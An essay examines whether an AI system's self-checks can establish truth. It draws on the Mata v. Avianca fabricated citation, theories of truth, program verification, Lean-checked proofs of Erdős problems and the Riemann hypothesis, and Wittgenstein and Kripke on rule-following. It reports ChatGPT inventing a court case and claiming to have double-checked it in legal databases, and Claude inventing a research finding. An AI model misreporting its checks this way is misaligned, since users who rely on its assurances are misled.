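# Internal rule-following and external correctness in judging AI outputs

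## Two standards for judging an output

An AI system's output can meet two standards. The first is following the system's rules and agreeing with its other outputs. The second is *external correctness*, which means being true of, or successful in, the world the output is about. An *internal check* tests an output using only the system's own rules, states and other outputs. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades, on several grounds, that a system that only manipulates symbols cannot establish external correctness through internal checks. The argument now matters in practice because developers routinely have language models check, grade and revise their own answers.

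In a 2023 lawsuit against the airline Avianca, Roberto Mata's lawyers filed a submission citing court decisions that one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got from the chatbot ChatGPT. Among them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which a federal appeals court had supposedly decided in 2019. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reproduces a transcript in which Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. The output was yes, with the full citation. When he asked for a source, the next output contained an apology for the confusion, a report of "double-checking", and an assurance that the case was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal research databases. The answers were fluent and agreed with one another, but the case does not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, recorded that the appeals court's clerk had confirmed the decision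 was not authentic. Its docket number belonged to an unrelated case.

We can judge ChatGPT's answer by whether it was true and by whether ChatGPT did what its rules or training called for. It is easy to tell whether the answer was true, at least once someone has asked the clerk. Judging whether ChatGPT followed its rules or training is harder and requires some account of what a language model is.

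### What a language model does

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. Millière and Buckner (2026) give the standard description in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Text enters the network as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the network converts each token into a list of numbers. During *pretraining*, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of each token from the ones before it. In symbols, the model learns a probability P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a trained model might give its highest probability to "be". To write a passage, the model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

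A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless responses. Many developers also connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The results reach the model as more tokens, but they still count as outside evidence when a live database or a running program produced them. This makes a search different from a sentence saying that a search took place. ChatGPT's "double-checking" was only a sentence of this kind, generated like the rest of its output.

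*Language Writ Large* (2024) describes *computation* in the classical sense as applying rules to the shapes of symbols without regard to what the symbols refer to. A language model fits this description a little loosely, because no programmer wrote down its regularities and it works by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. But the arithmetic still starts from which tokens occur and in what order, and the numbers for "judge" resemble a judge no more than the word does. A language model therefore counts as a *symbol-manipulating system*, one that transforms tokens by rules or learned regularities that depend only on the tokens' form and arrangement.

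The label describes the model's operations without settling what they accomplish together. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. A training objective shapes a system but does not fully describe what the system can do.

### Doing what training calls for

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model, and the *Varghese* answer was one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a hallucination need not be a malfunction. They show that the statistical objective of pretraining would lead a model to produce some errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn from the rest of the text.

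Post-training could in principle fix this by teaching models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Developers who tune their models to these scores will tend to get models that guess.

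So whether ChatGPT did what its training called for depends on how one describes the training. A citation with a believable party name, a real court and a well-formed reference is roughly what the next-token objective favours. A confident guess is what the common scoring scheme favours. Yet developers also train for honesty, and by that aim the answer was a plain failure. The question of truth does not shift about in this way. Whichever description of the training one prefers, the court either decided the case or did not. (The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related line for ordinary software, between a program's fit with a model of its task and that model's fit with the world.)

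Agreement among outputs is also an internal matter, and it is weaker evidence of truth than contradiction is of error. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles with three different years, so they could tell that something was wrong without knowing the right answer. The excerpt of the supposed *Varghese* decision that the lawyers later filed also contradicted itself. Castel noted that it refers to a claim over one man's death and then describes the complaints of a different Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board. The short answers that Schwartz received contained no such contradiction, but their agreement did not show that they were true.

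Researchers who measure consistency tend to keep it separate from truth for this reason. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) treats self-consistency and "alignment with reality" as separate goals and reports no effective method for achieving both at once. In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models apply a medical concept across related prompts with how often they repeat known, clinician-validated mistakes when the same clinical situation appears in a different form. Across 440 model-concept pairs, greater self-consistency was associated with *more* repeated mistakes after adjusting for each model's benchmark performance. This association appeared mainly in comparisons between models. The result shows that a consistent model can be consistently wrong, but it is of little use for deciding which particular answer to distrust,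 because consistency on a concept within a single model did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

### What truth might be

The distinction between internal rule-following and external correctness assumes that truth is something other than how well statements fit together. Some philosophers disagree, and how far the two standards differ depends on one's account of truth.

On the *correspondence* view, a statement is true when things are as it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* gives the classic form, that a statement is true if and only if it corresponds to some fact. The view's main attraction is that it seems obvious. Descartes thought nobody could be ignorant of it, and in a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards it. It is harder to explain what facts are and what it means to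 correspond to them. "The appeals court never decided a case called *Varghese*" is true, but it is hard to say which part of reality it matches, since what makes it true seems to be an absence. Defenders often reply that correspondence reduces to ordinary relations between words and things, and is no more mysterious than those.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, a proposition is true under a *coherence* theory exactly when it coheres with a certain body of other propositions, called the *specified set*. Coherence has to mean more than consistency, because two propositions can each be consistent with a set and still contradict each other. More plausible versions require that the set entail the proposition, or that the propositions support one another as explanations. The theory is attractive because people test a claim by comparing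 it with other things they believe, since they cannot step outside all of their beliefs to compare it directly with reality. The best-known difficulty, raised by Bertrand Russell, is that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" also coheres with some set of propositions, so coherentists must explain why that set is the wrong one. They answer that the specified set must consist of things people actually believe, or would believe at the end of inquiry, and nobody believes that story about Austen.

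*Deflationists* think truth has no underlying nature of the kind both camps are looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997, last revised June 2026) builds the view around a schema: ⟨p⟩ is true if, and only if, p. "Snow is white" is true just in case snow is white, and on this view there is nothing more of substance to add. The word "true" is useful because it lets people generalise. A judge can say that everything in a brief is true without repeating the brief. The view is attractive because it is economical, but truth seems to help explain some things. People with true beliefs about where a party is tend to get there, and that looks like a general law about truth. Deflationists reply that the law merely combines many particular cases (if she believes it is at 17 Elm Street, and it *is* at 17 Elm Street, she will arrive). Critics doubt that this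 accounts for systematic success.

On the correspondence view, the two standards can diverge because whether *Varghese* is a real case depends on what a court did, not on ChatGPT's other outputs. Deflationism gives the same result with a simpler theory. On that view, "*Varghese* is a real case" is true if and only if *Varghese* is a real case, and that condition doesn't involve ChatGPT.

A coherence theorist, who takes truth to be coherence with a specified set of propositions, would explain the error differently but could still reject the answer. On the usual versions of the theory, the set is what people believe, or would come to believe with enough inquiry, and it includes the clerk's records. *Varghese* does not cohere with those records, so it is false. The two standards still differ, because an output can fit one model's outputs without fitting this much larger body of belief. They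 would coincide only if the specified set were the model's own outputs, but then two models that contradicted each other could both be right, which no coherentist has a reason to want.

Coherence can also be used more modestly, as evidence of truth rather than as what truth consists in. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if coherence is the test of truth, then truth itself must be coherence, because otherwise nothing would guarantee that the test works. Nicholas Rescher replied that a good test can be fallible. Someone who agrees with Rescher can hold a correspondence view of truth and still look for coherence. An engineer who samples a model's answer ten times and compares the results is in roughly this position.

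### Three claims under one slogan

"Correctness cannot be established from inside" is a slogan, and people use it for at least three different claims.

The *rule claim* is that nothing inside a system determines which rule it is following. Suppose ChatGPT had produced only genuine citations up to the day Schwartz used it. That record would fit the rule "cite decisions that exist" and the rule "cite whatever looks most like the citations in the training text" equally well. The two rules give different results only at *Varghese*, and somebody has to say which one made *Varghese* a mistake. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) uses the distinction behind this claim, Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between *following* a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely *acting according to* one.

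The *reference claim* is that nothing inside a system fixes what its symbols are about. This is close to the symbol grounding problem, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes as the question of how a system's representations could have meaning independently of outside interpreters. The claim matters for truth because a sentence's truth depends on its meaning as well as on the world. For "snow is white" to be true, snow must be white and the sentence must mean that snow is white. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé formalize this by treating a model's output as only a sequence of tokens until a user's interpretation maps it to a proposition about the world. If the reference claim is right, *Varghese* was false only under a reading that Schwartz and the court supplied.

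According to the *verification claim*, nothing inside the system can show that a given output is true, even setting aside the doubts raised by the other two claims. This would hold if the rule were "cite only decisions that exist" and every word meant what lawyers mean by it. Similarly, everyone knows the rule for compiling a printed telephone directory and what the names and numbers stand for, but studying its pages will not reveal whether a particular subscriber moved house last week.

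People can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A philosopher might think that a model's words refer to real courts because the people who wrote its training text used them that way, and still doubt that the model can verify anything about those courts. Someone else might accept the rule claim for both people and machines without drawing any conclusion about verification. Evidence also bears on the claims differently. An experiment in which models catch their own errors is relevant to verification but has little bearing on what determines a rule.

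### Correct, reliably correct, shown to be correct

The verification claim is about showing that an output is true, which is different from the output being true. Suppose a model guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to get it right. The answer is correct, but not *reliably* correct, because the same procedure would fail for almost every other stranger. Nobody has *shown* it to be correct until someone checks, for example, the birth certificate, and checking that one answer doesn't make the model's guesses any more reliable. A system that is right 999 times in a thousand is reliable, but it still gives one wrong answer in every thousand.

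Reliability is hard to infer from performance alone. Millière and Buckner note that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test questions were in its training text or because some superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. Small changes to the wording may then lower the score. A long run of correct answers is evidence of competence, but later results can overturn that conclusion.

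Floridi and colleagues distinguish precisely between truth and support. They treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and count it true if the actual world is in the set. Their benchmark for support is the set of propositions that a suitably idealised human could draw from reliable content. They call an output proposition outside this benchmark a hallucination, meaning that it lacks warrant, whereas Kalai and colleagues use the word to mean a falsehood. Under the Floridi definition, a hallucination may be true by accident, and a fully warranted output may be false because the human sources were wrong.

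In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude summarised a paper on poetry workshops and environmental change and reported that it proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) says he caught the error because he had written the paper, and that he could not have spotted it from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's. He also says that newer models make fewer such mistakes in his own use. That is a gain in reliability, but someone reading a single summary still needs to open the source to check it.

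The standard for showing that a statement is true should be one that people can meet. An old objection to the correspondence theory is that if truth were correspondence, knowledge would be impossible, because no one can get outside their own mind to compare a thought with reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on correspondence replies that although water is H₂O, a person can find out that a glass contains water by tasting it, without a chemical analysis. In the same way, someone can find out that a statement is true without inspecting the correspondence itself. The clerk who searched the court's records met any reasonable standard, and so did Illingworth. Under the verification claim, such evidence must come from outside the system whose output is in question.

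## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal proof looks like an exception to the verification claim. A computer can check a proof line by line, using only the form of the symbols, and confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises without consulting any outside source. Computer scientists have studied such proofs for programs since the 1960s and were arguing about what the proofs show decades before language models could write them.

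### The moon over Thule

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Nobody launched a counterattack. The system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, so the people assessing the alert thought an attack very unlikely. The station had actually detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen.

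Smith (1985) told this story in *The Limits of Correctness*, addressed to a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war. The US Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on *program verification*, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. Smith thought a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

Smith reasoned that programmers cannot deal with the world in all its detail, so they first settle on a *model*, a simplified conception of the part that matters. For example, in the model behind a traffic light, a vehicle is something with enough metal to trigger a detector under the street, which is why the lights often fail to change for cyclists. Smith therefore distinguished the program, the model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, and correctness proofs are part of that theory,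 but Smith held that nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world. He argued that the program at Thule matched its model, but the model did not include the moon.

A correctness proof also needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program is supposed to achieve. For a milk round, the specification might be to visit every shop once by the shortest route, and the program would give the actual turns. The proof shows that anything that follows the program will meet the specification. But people write the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so Smith concluded that the proof establishes only "relative consistency", the agreement of two formal descriptions. He thought that calling this correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

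Suppose a program must split a number into two factors, and its specification requires that, given C, it produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds one that works, and proves that the program meets the specification. They then enter 14, expecting 2 and 7, and get 1 and 14. The proof contains no mistake, because 1 × 14 = 14. The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself, but forgot to require them. If they now add that neither A nor B may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification. Each fix depends on a person noticing that an answer isn't what they wanted.

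Smith made a similar point about simulations. A simulated sky contains only what its designers thought to put there, so it cannot reveal what they left out. He still thought the proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces programmers to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes along the way.

### The dispute over program verification

Much of Smith's description was uncontroversial among people who verified programs. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) describes a program as correct relative to a specification when it logically implies that specification. Almost everyone in software engineering already accepted that proving this does not guarantee that the program does what the user intended. Ladkin agreed with Smith that requirements are the weak point, but he rejected the conclusion that verification can never show that a system does what people want.

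Ladkin's main objection was that some requirements are mathematical. A program that computes greatest common divisors doesn't need a model of a patient or a missile. Its specification directly describes what the user cares about, whereas a drug-dispensing program has to rely on a rough model of a patient's body. Ladkin also argued that if people could reach the world only through models, they couldn't tell whether any model fitted it. Since they sometimes can, they must sometimes be able to describe the world directly. This is a good reply to the claim that every specification rests on a dubious model, but it doesn't address the Thule case. Ladkin himself listed the early-warning system among those whose match with the users' intentions nobody can precisely establish.

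The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different doubt in 1988. He argued that a proof concerns a program as an abstract object, while the program that runs is a physical thing in a machine's memory. Since no proof about the abstract program can guarantee how the physical one will behave, he concluded that program verification is impossible in principle. Ladkin's paper contains a way to accommodate this objection, which is to prove that either the hardware has failed or the system does P, rather than simply that the system does P. If the system then fails to do P, the fault is in the hardware rather than the program.

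Selmer Bringsjord replied in 2015 that Fetzer's argument refutes itself. Fetzer uses reasoning to discredit a method of checking reasoning, and people follow his reasoning with brains, which are also physical and make mistakes. If a proof can't establish anything because it relies on a physical process that can fail, neither can Fetzer's argument. The reply seems right against the claim that verification is impossible in principle, but it is weaker against the modest claim that a machine can break down while running a proved program, which is true and which Fetzer could have kept.

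In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) says he thinks the argument works only against someone who would stop testing once they had a proof, which people who verify systems do not do. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functional correctness, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct. They also test the kernel's speed and whether its interface is the one they intended, which is the question Smith raised. Paulson also reports that researchers looking for bugs in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, found them in the unverified parts. Testing alone would be a poor substitute for proof, because software can fail on one unusual combination of inputs even if it works on all the others. So a proof supports a prediction about a real machine when there is also evidence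 that the machine works as the proof assumes.

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, look for holes, restate it and use the result elsewhere. They objected that proofs about programs would never go through this process because they were so long and tedious that nobody would want to read them. Computers have since removed a good part of this problem, because they can check steps that no colleague would read. But colleagues who read and use a theorem also notice when it isn't the one its author meant to prove, and checking the steps by computer doesn't reveal that.

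### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the *proof assistant*, or program for writing and checking formal proofs, behind most of the recent AI results. It rose quickly from a small start. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), for several years only its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Sebastian Ullrich were adding code to it. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate a complicated new proof, and they did.

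A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. In Lean's logic, a statement is a *type*, a description of a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type, called a *proof term*. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is therefore a function that takes such a pair and swaps its two parts. Lean checks this proof by confirming that the function accepts an object of type "P and Q" and returns one of type "Q and P". Proofs of deep theorems are much larger, but Lean checks them in the same way.

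A small part of Lean called the *kernel* does this final check. The rest of the software helps people build proof terms, and it doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any term that doesn't fit its statement. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a language model found its proof by guessing or after ten thousand failed attempts. Users do have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to read, and users can check the same proof with independently written kernels.

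When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement in the file follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions in the file and assuming the kernel and the computer worked properly. A reader still has to check that the author hasn't added an axiom or left a gap marked "sorry", though software can do this. The reader must also check that the definitions and the statement mean what their names suggest, which the kernel can't verify.

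In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced on the Lean users' forum a formal equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It described the result as "verified without sorry", where "sorry" is Lean's marker for a missing proof. Within minutes, another user pointed to a line whose comment described the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub, or a placeholder for a definition not yet written. Lean can check a theorem about a stub as rigorously as any other, but the theorem is then about the placeholder rather than the zeta function.

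Most slips are harder to see. Boris Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes several that he met while formalizing questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In two cases, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, gave a valid proof for a problem that had been stated incorrectly. In problem 480, someone had typed m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so its mathematical library, Mathlib, uses conventions such as setting division by zero equal to 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited the typo together with one such convention. In problem 56, the known counterexample, which two mathematicians found in 1994, involves a parameter equal to 212. Aristotle found one with numbers as small as 2, because the written conjecture lacked a condition that everyone had taken for granted.

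### The easier version of Erdős problem 124

One Friday night in November 2025, Alexeev gave Aristotle the formal statements of several open Erdős problems and went to bed. He woke to an email saying Aristotle had solved problem 124. It had done so without human help, and Lean had checked the proof.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The bases can be any whole numbers of at least 3 for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 20 can be written as 9 + 3 + 1 + 7, where 9, 3 and 1 are powers of 3 and 7 is a power of 7.

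Erdős published two versions of this question, which differ over whether the number 1, the zeroth power of every base, may be used. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in an open library of formal conjectures, states both. Erdős's 1997 version allows 1s. The version in a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li allows only powers from some chosen exponent upwards, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The difference looks like a technicality, because the question is about large numbers and a few small exceptions don't matter. For example, 5 is 4 + 1 if 1s are allowed, but has no such sum if they aren't.

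The 1s matter a great deal to the proof. Put all the powers of all the bases in one list in increasing order. A known result called Brown's criterion guarantees that every positive whole number is a sum of entries from such a list, provided that the list starts with 1 and each entry x is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it. For a base d, let dᵐ be its first power not yet listed, so that dᵐ is at least x. The powers of d already listed add up to

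1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The criterion requires this, so the easier version is true. If the list starts at a higher power, each base's total is smaller by a fixed amount and the list no longer starts with 1, so the argument fails.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before everyone went crazy, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, explained that Aristotle had correctly proved something Erdős had asked, but this was the easier version of the problem and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s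 AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who similarly said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. In May 2026 the Google DeepMind library still listed the harder version as a conjecture.

Neither Lean nor Aristotle made a mistake here, and perhaps no one mistranslated the problem. Bloom suggested that Erdős may have miswritten it himself in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. The case resembles Smith's factoring program, except that 30 years passed before anyone saw the equivalent of the 1 and the 14. The result was also useful because mathematicians now know which version of the problem is worth working on.

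Such cases are common enough that mathematicians plan for them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom often has to work out the most sensible reading of an ambiguous Erdős problem before he lists it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, found that many of the listed problems are flawed when read literally, so an expert still has to judge whether a solution answers the intended question. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a system that proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The same search also found several misformalizations in the literature.

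Epoch AI, a research group, handles the problem in its benchmark of Erdős conjectures by fixing each statement before any model sees it. It took most of its Lean statements from the Google DeepMind library. For the rest, it used software to draft statements, and Bloom reviewed each draft against the original problem. A model succeeds only if it submits a proof of the statement, or of its negation, that passes a separate checking program. The model therefore cannot change the question, and a named person remains responsible for judging what the statement means.

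### The Riemann hypothesis

AI systems soon moved on to harder problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, January 2026) presents what it describes as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean.

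In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step. In the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

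One day would be far too short for people to referee a proof of this size. It was enough here because computers checked the 17 million lines, and people could concentrate on the few that state the theorem. When the proof appeared, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to make sure the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis.

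They were in a far better position than the readers of González's file. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, before there was a proof it could be adjusted to fit. They had also proved well-known facts about Mathlib's zeta function that a stub would not satisfy, including that ζ(2) = π²/6 and that the function equals Euler's product over the prime numbers. Each theorem is evidence that the definition captures the function mathematicians have in mind, and together they make a mistake in it very unlikely. By contrast, the statement of Problem 124 was new to Lean and, by Bloom's account, few people had ever thought seriously about the problem.

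### Why mathematics suits this kind of check

Lean is separate from the language model whose proof it checks, but it too only manipulates symbols. Without evidence from a camera, database or witness, it can show that a mathematical statement follows from the axioms, and for most purposes mathematicians treat that as showing that the statement is true. So the verification claim is too strong if it means that no system working only on symbols can establish that anything is correct.

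Smith anticipated this exception, writing that the relation between model and world is fairly unproblematic in mathematics because its subject matter is itself a world of models and abstract structures. A mathematician who has the right definition of a prime number can reason about primes without checking for changes in the world. The axioms themselves could still be inconsistent, and a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that a system like Lean cannot rule this out by its own means, though few mathematicians worry about it.

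A proof checker can establish much less in other subjects. For example, from the premise that a federal appeals court's records contain a decision in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case ChatGPT invented, someone could formally derive that the court decided the case. Lean would accept the derivation even though the premise is false. Paulson makes the same distinction between the Pythagorean theorem, which one can prove on paper, and the roundness of the earth, which someone has to observe. A proof guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and premises about courts, radar echoes or patients have to come from observation.

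### Can a language model's proof be properly mathematical?

Some philosophers doubt that the method works this well even in mathematics. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that proofs from language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. Ordinary good evidence doesn't meet their standard for such justification. The Miller-Rabin test, for example, can make it as probable as one likes that a large number is prime, but mathematicians don't count the result as a proof.

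Tanswell and Berg point out that a language model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a concept that matches addition in every case so far but departs from it in the next. This problem is related to the rule-following paradox. The model's past success therefore gives only a probability that its next answer is correct. They also doubt that human checking helps much, because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and a model's errors can turn up anywhere in confident, fluent prose, including in routine passages that a competent mathematician would never get wrong. More reliable models could make this worse, because checkers' attention drifts when there are almost no errors to find.

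They anticipate the reply that Lean can do the checking, and answer it by considering *autoformalization*, in which a language model translates an ordinary proof into Lean. Lean may reject the result because of an error in the translation. It may also accept a translation in which the model has trivialized the theorem, added an assumption or made the proof circular. Someone would therefore have to check the translation, which brings back the problem of human attention.

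This is a sound warning about translated theorems, but it does not apply when people settle on a Lean statement first and the model then has to prove it. Aristotle received problem 124 in that form, and no informal proof existed for it to misrepresent. Even if a model has learned a deviant version of addition, the kernel uses the definition in Lean's library and rejects any step that needs a different one. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer making nearly this point, that a model's unreliability does not matter when it generates formal proofs of theorems "we have already stated". Ringer's claim depends heavily on the theorem already having been stated.

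Tanswell and Berg could still answer that trust in Lean is trust in a physical computer, and so a matter of probability. But they themselves report a good reply to that argument. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check an enormous number of cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. When critics objected that this made the theorem depend on an experiment, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that traditional proofs also depend on an empirical matter, whether people have calculated correctly. Mathematicians have largely accepted the four-colour theorem. If a Lean proof falls short of the special standard, the reason must be something other than the chance of error.

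The better candidate is understanding. Tanswell and Berg discuss the standard of *surveyability*, which requires that a rational person can grasp and verify the proof as a whole. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of Lean, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in the form Alpöge released, gives excellent reason to believe the theorem but very little insight into why it holds. This is a loss, but it comes from the proof's length. The classification of finite simple groups, which people proved, also runs to thousands of pages that no individual can survey. By contrast, the easier version of problem 124 has a proof that fits in a paragraph, and Sothanaphan turned the Lean proof for problem 728 into ordinary mathematics that anyone with the training can follow. A reader who works through either proof has the same kind of justification as a reader of Euclid, regardless of where the proof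 came from.

Their worry about attention still applies to checking hundreds of new formal statements, because people easily miss the few errors when nearly all the statements are fine. Checking one famous statement, with definitions that mathematicians have tested for years, is manageable. The *Formal Conjectures* project, which maintains the Google DeepMind library, includes a note on the accuracy of its own statements, because errors in a statement usually come to light only when someone tries to prove it. Alexeev found misformalization more frequent than he had expected, and thinks mathematicians need better tools for detecting it.

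## What makes one way of following a rule the right one

Lean can check a step of arithmetic against the definition of addition in its library. A language model adding on its own has only its trained weights, and no training set contains every sum. Its answers so far fit addition, but they also fit other rules that give different answers to sums it has not yet been given. According to the rule claim, nothing inside the system determines which of these rules it is following. Wittgenstein raised the same problem about people.

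### The pupil who goes on differently

Sections 185 to 242 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) begin with a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. The teacher's order is "+2", and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. He then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he took the order to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Showing him the earlier examples again won't help, because they fit his rule as well as the teacher's.

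Any finite series fits more than one rule. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) gives the example 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is to double, 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 alternately, and 7004 under the paper's cubic formula.

The teacher could explain what "+2" means, but the pupil could take the words of the explanation in an unexpected way too. In section 201 Wittgenstein states the result as a paradox. If any course of action can be made to accord with a rule on some interpretation, it can also be made to conflict with the rule on another, and then there is neither accord nor conflict. He thought the paradox came from assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, and he did not conclude that nobody follows rules. People learn rules through training and correction, and they show their understanding in what they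 go on to do.

Section 258 describes a case with no training or correction. Someone keeps a diary and writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation occurs. No one else can check the entries, and the diarist has no definition of "S" apart from the feeling that this is the same sensation again. Wittgenstein says that here "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that we can't talk about "right". A better memory wouldn't help the diarist, because there is no standard for the memory to match.

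ChatGPT's assurances about *Varghese*, the court decision it invented, were like the diary in having no support except more of the same output. But they used public words such as "case" and "court", so unlike the diary, they could be wrong.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", without fully endorsing it. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer is 5, because by "+" she has always meant *quus*:

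x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he asks whether her sign "+" stood for addition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he grants her a perfect memory and flawless arithmetic, so his doubt is not about what she can know. He wants to know what fact made it true that she meant addition. Any fact she offers must pick out plus rather than quus, and it must also show that she *ought* to answer 125, given what she meant.

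Her past answers don't settle whether she meant addition or quus, because they all involved numbers below 57, where the two functions agree. A mental image doesn't settle it either. She may picture two heaps of marbles being pushed together, but that image doesn't determine how to apply it, and someone who meant quus could picture the same thing.

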